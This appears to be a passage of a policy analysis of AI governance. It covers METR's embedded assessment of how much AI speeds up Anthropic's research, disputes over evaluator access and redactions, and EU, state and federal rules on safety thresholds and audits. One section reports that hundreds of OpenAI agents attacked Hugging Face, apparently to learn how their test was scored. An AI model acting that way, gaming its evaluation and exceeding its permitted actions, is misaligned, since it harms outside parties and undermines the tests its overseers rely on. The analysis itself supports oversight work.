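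thezvi reproduces METR's summary of what it could examine. The list includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, the computing power used in training, headcount, spending on AI agents, internal surveys, and historical data on how efficient Anthropic's training methods had become. METR also conducted about fifteen interviews with key staff. Their scope was wide, but Anthropic had excluded particularly sensitive topics in advance, and in a few cases it withheld relevant data as too sensitive.

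Two Anthropic researchers worked closely with METR, collecting data, running analyses and commenting on drafts of the reasoning. METR believes that nobody at the company knows more than they do about measuring this acceleration. Their help surely improved the assessment, but it also made METR depend on the people it was assessing to explain the data. On the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, the access looks closer to AAL-2 than AAL-1, though METR used it to study one question rather than the company's risks as a whole.

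#### The estimate and its uncertainty

METR's main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that the research organisation Epoch AI uses to combine results from many benchmarks into one score. The calculation compares two rates of growth:

*acceleration = points gained per year since October 2025 ÷ points gained per year before then*

METR estimated that Anthropic's best models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. By that estimate, one year's progress would have taken about two years at the earlier pace.

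The interval doesn't include the uncertainty from METR's choices about how to do the analysis. Bot Mutiny reports that reasonable alternatives gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from every developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that the figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models were too low, or because Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

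After considering the rest of the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models around twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3, and the team still disagreed internally. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80 percent.

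METR gave reasons why the estimate might be too high or too low. The index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen further very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much models improved in practical use.

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, people using the company's best internal model estimated that they were around twelve times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them, and because gains in individual productivity don't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

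#### Whether METR and Anthropic disagreed

News reports contrasted METR's result with Anthropic's September system card, in which the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. The two conclusions conflict less than they appear to, because several different numbers were being cited.

| Figure | Where it comes from | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, as thezvi reports it | Anthropic's estimate of the speedup in September |
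| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | Acceleration without METR's newest data on unreleased models |
| 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) | METR | Growth in AECI, including newer unreleased models |
| About 2 (1.3 to 3) | METR | Its overall judgment about well-specified tasks in October |
| About 12 | Polls of Anthropic's staff | Individuals' own estimates of their productivity |

A true acceleration of 1.9 would be consistent with "at least 1.5", and the intervals around all the benchmark estimates are wide enough to overlap. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR says the gap between 1.7 and 1.9 arises because its figure includes data from new models that Anthropic had not released. Three such models finished training between July and October. thezvi points out that, with public models alone, one could still argue that progress had jumped once, with the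 model Mythos, and then continued at its old rate. The newer models made that argument very hard to defend.

None of these figures measures quite what the threshold describes. METR's 1.9 is the total acceleration from every cause, while the threshold concerns the part that AI is responsible for. If AI caused 80 percent of the increase, the pace with AI's contribution alone would be

*1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72*

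times the old one. If AI and the other causes multiply each other's effects instead of adding to them, the answer is still about 1.7. For AI's contribution to reach a factor of two by itself, the total acceleration would have to be 2.25, which is well inside METR's interval. So METR's numbers leave open whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold in October. They do make it hard to be confident that it hadn't.

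The choice of baseline period also matters. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, but Anthropic referred to progress from 2018 to 2024 when it introduced the factor of two. If progress was unusually slow in METR's baseline period, doubling that rate would be a smaller change than the threshold was meant to catch.

Even so, Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR published, based on its expectations for future models. The assessment can't fully explain that decision, but it made an independent figure public just before the company had to state its position.

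#### The missing evidence

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about a hundred pages. In exchange for access, METR had agreed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the missing material. It was also free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

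In the resulting document, METR describes a good deal of evidence as important but can't share it. METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgment far more than was ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so another evaluator might have read it differently.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat reprints. He accepted that they made it harder for others to check METR's work, but argued that details of what was driving the speedup were commercially sensitive and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That would worsen the risk METR was worried about.

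His argument is better than the usual appeal to trade secrets, because the evidence of danger here is itself dangerous information. It supports keeping that evidence from the public, but not from a second qualified reader. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. thezvi would like Congress to request this one, by subpoena if necessary. If a second team read the full hundred pages and reached a similar number, outsiders would have much more reason to believe it, and competitors would have learned nothing.

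### Evaluators inside the companies

McCandlish distinguished this assessment, which Anthropic had begun arranging earlier in the year, from the embedded evaluators that the company promised in September. An evaluator who works inside the company can notice things that nobody thought to include in an annual reviewer's document requests.

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Anthropic had not yet decided what Faculty would see or how Faculty would report. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) added METR and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, and mentioned early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

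METR got the best terms. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models. These exclusions would do little to hinder a compliance review, though a company could make the exclusion for privileged material quite broad by copying its lawyers into discussions it would rather not disclose.

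Anthropic is developing three tiers of access.

| Tier | Work and access | Right to publish | Evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Without approval, subject to redactions that the evaluator may publicly challenge | None named |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

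SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, and Anthropic has told it that it may get broader rights later. Starting new evaluators on a small task makes some sense. But a first-tier evaluator who hopes for promotion needs Anthropic's approval both to publish and to move up, which makes it harder to report bad news. Readers should assume that Anthropic was comfortable with the publication of any first-tier report.

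#### The dispute over publication

These terms followed a dispute. In September, Amodei wrote that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Yet as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, published in The Indian Express. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

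Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract of a kind that AI companies already use with some evaluators. It can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the AI company's consent.

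If the company decides what is confidential, a right to redact confidential information can remove as much as a right to approve the text, as METR's November report shows. Under Anthropic's October terms, its redactions of METR's embedded work must be narrowly defined, and METR may question them in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic therefore has a reason to redact sparingly, because a public dispute would bring bad publicity, but METR's right to object doesn't let it reverse a redaction.

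The companies' other worry was that evaluators would carry secrets to a competitor. Measures under discussion included having employees watch the embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. Staff are less likely to admit a problem to an outsider when a colleague is sitting next to them, and Homewood and colleagues already list self-censorship among the practical obstacles to reviews. METR's own proposals, published the day before its agreement with Anthropic, included private interviews with staff. Barring whole organisations from simultaneous work would shrink a field that already has few qualified evaluators, though barring individuals seems fairly reasonable.

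More than 200 scientists and researchers signed an open letter calling for fully independent assessments, broad access to models, and protection for evaluators against retaliation by the companies, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of the Reuters report. Existing frameworks offered little of this. SaferAI's 2025 assessment had found that none of the twelve companies promised not to interfere with outside findings. Anthropic has since told METR that the company can't veto METR's findings, which is close to such a promise, but it covers only one evaluator, under an arrangement Anthropic offered voluntarily.

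#### An inquiry after the event

METR and Redwood Research had already investigated OpenAI from the inside after its agents attacked Hugging Face that July. METR reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, mainly, it seemed, to find out how their test was scored.

No outside test could have established this. The investigators could work from records of what the agents had done and written to one another, and the incident gave them a specific question to answer. But without query access, they couldn't rerun the situation with one detail changed to see whether the agents would have behaved differently. This kind of inquiry also begins only after something has visibly gone wrong, so it would not have examined a model that crossed a threshold without incident.

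РБК-Україна reports that OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public information before publication, though the researchers gave assurances that the main conclusions had not changed. Those assurances deserve some trust because the researchers' own reputations were at stake. Emphasis still matters, however, and readers who see only the final version can't tell whether a finding was moved from page 1 to page 20.

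### The objections

#### Leaks

Companies' concern about leaks has some basis. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that counted 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to access the bank Capital One's data. A reviewer of an AI company might learn how it protects its weights, or pick up training know-how that a competitor would pay well for.

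The count is hard to interpret without knowing how many reviews and contracts went smoothly in the same two decades. Banks and cloud providers, which have much to lose, routinely let private firms review their security. These reviewers also find weaknesses that the companies can fix. Homewood and colleagues recommend the precautions those industries use, such as vetting reviewers, logging every file they open, splitting duties among them, and keeping the most sensitive documents in one room. Compliance reviewers also don't need access to the model weights, which are the most valuable secret.

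#### Cost

Reviews take up the time of the people a company can least spare. The two researchers who helped METR that autumn were, by METR's account, the best informed at Anthropic on the subject. Some of the costs don't shrink with the size of the company, so Homewood and colleagues worry that small developers couldn't afford a review. They suggest a simpler review for them, with a single employee to coordinate it. The objection is weak for companies at the frontier. Anthropic hosted six outsiders in the month before one of the largest share sales ever planned, and it seems to have managed the extra work.

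#### Too few reviewers

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who welcomed METR's access but thought "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that they would receive more internal documents than they could read, and that the problems they missed would be in the parts they never reached.

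Six people can't read everything, but they can take samples, as financial auditors do. Suppose a company made 100 decisions covered by its framework and broke its own rules in five of them. A reviewer who examines 20 of the decisions, chosen at random, has a 68 percent chance of finding at least one of the breaches. If there was only one breach, the chance is 20 percent. A small team therefore has a good chance of detecting repeated breaches but will probably miss a single one, which might be serious. It should examine the highest-risk releases in full and sample the rest. The reviewer has to choose the sample, because these odds don't hold if the company chooses it.

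The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work. A company might use this view to keep outsiders in a minor role, but the approach also suits a small team. Six people can cover far more by checking the company's tests and repeating a few of them than by trying to do all the testing themselves.

#### Reviewers who depend on the reviewed

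An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to avoid losing that client. METR avoids the most obvious form of this conflict because it runs on donations and accepts no payment for its risk assessments. Companies do give it free access to models, and Bot Mutiny reports that METR used most of its free tokens at Anthropic for data analysis.

Evaluators can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR can't do this work unless companies let it in, and Anthropic and OpenAI choose who assesses them. An evaluator that publishes a harsh report might not be invited back, and everyone involved knows this. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally, but almost any evaluator of a frontier company depends on that company's cooperation.

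METR's record is fairly encouraging evidence that it is independent and that Anthropic tolerates some criticism. METR criticised Anthropic's February report in May and got much deeper access in August. Then, while Anthropic was preparing to go public, METR published its finding that the company had understated its pace. No rule requires Anthropic to tolerate this, and a future management could take a different view.

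Brundage and colleagues propose several formal safeguards. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between audit and company jobs. Standard terms would prevent companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. They also propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of US listed companies. Such a body would reassure the public only if companies had to use an accredited auditor, which no voluntary scheme can guarantee.

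#### Nothing settled to audit

METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing for herself and not her employer, raised a more basic doubt in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worried that it was too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies don't make standardized safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled method of measuring whether a model would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but it's hard to tell whether training merely taught the models to do well on them.

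An accountant can compare a company's books with accepted rules, but an evaluator conducting an adequacy review has no comparable rules for certifying that a model is safe. If readers mistake the evaluator's opinion for a measurement, the audit could leave them worse informed. Cotra proposes that companies publish the evidence itself so that many people can argue about it and standards can develop, which Anthropic's redactions prevented six weeks later.

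Her objection has much less force against compliance reviews. A reviewer doesn't need a new science to check whether a committee met before a launch. At present, outsiders usually have only the company's word for it, which doesn't settle the question. Thresholds like Anthropic's factor of two are harder to review, because the reviewer has to determine how fast the company's research is going before deciding whether it complied. METR spent eleven weeks on that, with better access than any outsider had been given before, and ended with a range from 1.3 to 3.

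## What the law requires of thresholds and outside checks

METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to it. A law could require that kind of access, or penalize a company for ignoring its own thresholds. The useful questions about each law or proposal are whether it requires a company to state thresholds, whether it binds the company to the thresholds it states, whether it requires an outside check, and what penalty it sets.

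### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, these companies must evaluate the model, assess and mitigate its systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Thresholds come from the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025; Article 55 doesn't mention them. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

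For each systemic risk, a signatory must set measurable tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The signatory also writes acceptance criteria, which explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in its tests. It may develop or release the model only if it finds the risks acceptable. Otherwise it has to act, for example by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

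The code requires every signatory to cover four risks: hacking, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has tiers for all four, but version 2 of its Preparedness Framework has no capability thresholds for manipulation or loss of control. The first version, from December 2023, set risk levels for the similar categories of persuasion and model autonomy, but OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category in April 2025. The code still requires the company to set tiers for manipulation.

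The company still decides where to put the tiers and what counts as acceptable. METR (2025) published a sample framework, based mainly on the code, that companies can copy and fill in. METR cautioned that the sample might not be fully compliant and that it did not believe the document "reduces risks to acceptable levels". A company could probably satisfy much of the code on paper with a similar document and remain fairly unsafe.

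Article 55 of the Act requires a company to mitigate systemic risks however little its framework promises. The code also requires the company to have independent outside evaluators test the model, unless it can show that the model is as safe as one already assessed, or it has searched properly and found nobody qualified. With so few evaluators, the second exception could matter a good deal.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a company to restrict or recall a model. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies send their full frameworks and model reports to the Commission's AI Office, but they have to publish only summaries, and only when necessary.

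### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. According to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*, the law's thresholds for coverage are 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in revenue. Companies at the frontier seem unlikely to stay just below these thresholds, as some critics fear they will, because a larger model is worth far more to them than the paperwork costs.

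A developer above both lines must publish a framework describing how it defines and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. The statute defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It doesn't set the capability level at which a company must act or a maximum acceptable probability of such an incident.

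The developer must then follow its framework. If it doesn't, the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest company covered. A finding that a company broke the law might hurt it more than the penalty, especially if it has shareholders or is negotiating with outside evaluators.

SB 53 does not require outside checks. A company's framework must describe how it uses third parties to assess risks, and its reports on new models must state how far outside evaluators took part, but the company could truthfully report that none did. It must also send the state regular summaries of its assessments of risk from internal use. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance,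 so enforcement would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

It can also be hard to tell what counts as a breach. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as High for hacking, and its framework linked that level to safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that these safeguards were needed only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. An attorney general bringing a case would have to persuade a court to reject OpenAI's reading of its own framework.

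If a company has two frameworks, SB 53 applies to the one it adopted under the law. Anthropic wrote its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. Mowshowitz takes this as proof that the company will make one submission for the law and a different one "for real". Anthropic has a reasonable defence, because a separate legal text lets it make more ambitious promises elsewhere without risking a fine for each one. But the attorney general may then be unable to directly enforce the promises that readers know best.

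### Why vague promises are safer

Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to write vague commitments. Suppose one company promises to keep successful misuse below 1 percent of attempts, and 2 percent succeed. It has broken its framework and could owe $1 million. If another company promises only "appropriate safeguards" and 10 percent succeed, it probably hasn't broken its framework, although its model is easier to misuse.

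A law that punishes companies for breaking their promises but sets no minimum for what they must promise gives them a reason to promise less. Companies can also change a promise to avoid breaking it. SB 53 requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days, so outsiders can see when it weakens a promise, but the law doesn't prevent it from doing so.

It is harder to show that companies have responded to this incentive. Most of the changes that Zhu found in successive frameworks weakened a commitment, but companies were already loosening their texts before SB 53 took effect, and commercial pressure could explain that as well as legal advice could. But SB 53 also makes a precise commitment more credible than it was, because before 2026 a company could break its framework without owing anyone money.

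In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study published on 10 November, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that one choice California must make at the start of implementing SB 53 is how detailed frameworks should be. They see the law as a way to produce evidence for later policy. In their account, companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies verify their claims.

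If the purpose is verification, a framework needs enough detail for an official to compare it with what the company did. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" is too vague for that, however good the safeguards are. California could require each framework to state a measure, a level and a rule for unclear results, while letting the company choose the level. That would make vague promises harder to write, but a company could still choose a level that is easy to meet, such as a promise that no more than 20 percent of misuse attempts will succeed.

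More detail also wouldn't show the attorney general that a breach had occurred. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs a stronger evaluation system, and they don't think SB 53 should be the last step. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) is more doubtful, calling the law "foundational but limited" and questioning whether disclosure-centred regulation can address catastrophic risk at all. The two views are compatible if disclosure is a starting point, but less so if Congress adopts the California model and goes no further.

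### Other state laws and bills

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators first passed would have prohibited a company from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, regardless of what the company had promised. Later amendments dropped that prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53, so a company must publish a framework and follow it, but doesn't have to let an outsider check that it does. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

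Illinois' SB 315 is also modelled on the California approach, but it requires annual independent audits from 2028 for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. This partly answers ARI's objection, because auditors will look for breaches without waiting for a whistleblower. But an auditor who checks only whether the company followed its own framework will still struggle to judge compliance with a term as vague as "appropriate safeguards".

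Two California bills focused on who does the checking. In its 2025 form, SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to set standards and certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, and a certified company would have gained some protection in court if its model later hurt someone. This would reward companies for meeting an outside standard, but a certifier that depends on developers for business might set an easy one, and injured people would then find it harder to sue.

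AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and follow rules on conflicts of interest, but it would not have required any developer to hire one. Both bills had to pass by 31 August 2026, the legislative session's deadline, and any bill that missed it has to start again.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. National Law Review describes its four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks whether those controls work, an independent external auditor or evaluator also tests them, and an independent board committee receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed.

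This resembles the three lines of defence in banking, with the board above them. The accord is more demanding than SB 53 on outside checks, because every signatory has agreed to have an auditor. But it doesn't require thresholds or specify who qualifies as an auditor, what the auditor must test, or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. It has no penalties, and no agency supervises it.

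National Law Review suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation, since its text includes the line "it may make sense to codify these steps". The signatories would find it somewhat awkward to argue later that independent audits are unworkable, though they could still argue about anything the accord leaves out.

### Taking the thresholds away from companies

ARI and a coalition of other groups wrote to Senate leaders on 16 September, asking for mandatory independent audits and for binding safety standards set by government rather than AI companies (ARI, 2026). Several proposals from the following weeks would take at least part of the decision about standards away from the companies.

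#### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for federal legislation, which he called an early outline. The first would require risk assessments, including for models that a company trains or uses only internally. Under the second, government agencies or licensed third parties would test models, and unsafe ones could be blocked. The third would embed evaluators in companies.

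The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build a more capable one, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. (Anthropic's own trial period is 14 days.) Gupta, in *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*, quotes Amodei comparing the limit to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, the rule would allow a company only four to six successive generations a year, though it wouldn't restrict how much each one improved on the last.

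The fifth principle is close to an if-then commitment written into law. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the authorities could stop a company from training or deploying a model that exceeded certain capability limits if its safeguards had not improved to match. Companies could no longer benefit from a vague condition, because they would not be the ones writing it. But officials would have to define the limits, and they would still face the difficulty of linking a test score to a level of harm.

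Four weeks earlier, Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raised a similar problem with proposals to pause self-improvement. He asked whether a rule would cover an engineer who uses a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or an agent that runs experiments and picks the best results. He thought it more practical to require evaluations of internal models before they help build successors, but wondered who would set the criteria. These are good questions for whoever drafts the bill. A waiting period avoids part of the difficulty, since it can cover all use of a new model in capability research without anyone having to decide which uses count as self-improvement.

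According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, made the more basic objection that Amodei had ignored the problem of aligning the officials who would have the power to stop AI. He also argued that rules for companies with large legal teams would let those companies shape the rules and shut out competitors. This second worry is partly justified, because the companies know the most about what is feasible and will be consulted. High revenue thresholds would spare most start-ups the cost of compliance, but the rules could still favour established methods.

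One way to limit an agency's power is to involve a court. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* describes an earlier draft that Anthropic had promoted in Congress. An outside evaluator would report an imminent danger to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and a federal judge would decide whether to halt the release. The draft applied only to risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. A judge could check a careless regulator, but could halt a release only when disaster was close, much later than under the fifth principle.

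Other critics think Amodei's plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who with Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". Amodei considers a full stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build such systems first. Trump has cited competition with China to argue for lighter rules. Amodei responds that tighter export controls would keep American companies far enough ahead to move more carefully.

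OpenAI has also proposed limits that companies would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, developers would have to show at each threshold that their safeguards were adequate before going further. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify where the threshold would be or how to pass.

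#### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the most developed federal bill on outside checks. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with other sponsors on 23 July. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the bill would require frontier developers to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations.

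Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes this kind of verification, praises the bill for holding companies and verifiers to one public standard, the "adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk", so that a company couldn't pass just by keeping an undemanding promise. Verifiers would compete for business, which could reward leniency, but the government could revoke the licence of a verifier that did poor work. "Adequate" is imprecise, so the standard would depend heavily on how verifiers interpreted it. Even Fathom wants the government to have more power to act early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

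The main dispute is over whether the bill should limit state laws. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in areas that include third-party audits, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It could therefore override Illinois's audit requirement before the first audit takes place. Supporters want to spare developers from having to follow different rules in different states, which is a fair concern if three states require three versions of the same report. Amodei and ARI want federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed.

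Trahan has moved towards their position. In a summary released on 19 November, she proposed keeping state laws that are more protective, but the bill text had not followed a week later. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also add audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

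#### A common hazard scale

An unsigned proposal from November, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), would have the government write the thresholds. The standards agency NIST, the national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. They would publish the scale within six months, after testing it against real incidents. The proposal bases the scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear hazards and the biosafety levels used for pathogens.

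A common scale would let outsiders compare companies, and a company couldn't lower its standard by rewriting its own framework. But the nuclear categories can rely on the quantity of radioactive material in a building, which inspectors can measure. Nobody has a comparable measurement of how much a model helps a terrorist. Six months would be enough to agree on broad descriptions, such as "meaningful help to novices", but probably not on anything more precise. An official scale might also be slow to change when a test saturates.

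The proposal would station federal examiners inside the most advanced developers, with full access to facilities and models. Unlike METR, they wouldn't need an invitation. They would also have the security clearances that outside testers often lack. Resident examiners don't guarantee that problems will be caught, since US regulators had staff in the largest banks before the 2008 crisis. But a bank couldn't ask them to leave for being critical. The proposal also includes penalties for companies that knowingly conceal serious risks, though it discusses the penalties in connection with AI for defence and intelligence.

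#### Other bills and their prospects

Two further House bills concern the power to delay or stop a model. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November, would require companies to let the National Security Agency review powerful models before release. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the review would last 30 days, that it could be extended by another 30, and that companies would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model. If the government missed its deadline, the company could release the model, so an understaffed agency would in effect approve models by default.

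The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it.

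In September, Senate negotiators were working on their own draft. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that the draft would create a duty of care and override state AI laws. That duty would apply whatever a company had promised, so it is another way to address vague commitments.

None of these federal proposals had become law by the start of December, and any bill that hasn't passed by 3 January will have to be introduced again. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to overcome a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, which he expects to be very hard to get without weakening the bill. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, hopes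 for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

### The answers compared

| Instrument and status | Must the company state thresholds? | Is it bound by them? | Must an outsider check? | Penalty or sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice, enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, if it signs the code | Yes under the code, and the Act's duty to mitigate risk applies anyway | Usually, under the code | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
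| California SB 53, in force | It must describe how it sets them | Yes | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much as in SB 53 | Yes | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Much as in SB 53 | Probably, on the same model | Yes, every year | Not confirmed |
| California SB 813, 2025 text | No, private bodies would set standards | Only if it sought certification | Only for certification | Loss of certification |
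| California AB 1405, 2025 text | No | No | No, but auditors would have to enrol | Falls on auditors |
| White House accord, voluntary | No | No | Yes, by its own commitment | None |
| FRONTIER Act, under revision | It must write a plan for severe risks | Verifiers would apply a public standard | Yes | Verifiers could lose their licences |
| Amodei's principles, no bill text | No, the law would set limits | It would be bound by the legal limits | Yes | Authorities could block training or release |
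| *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, proposal | No, agencies would set hazard levels | It would be bound by the official levels | Yes, resident federal examiners | Civil penalties for concealing risks in defence AI |
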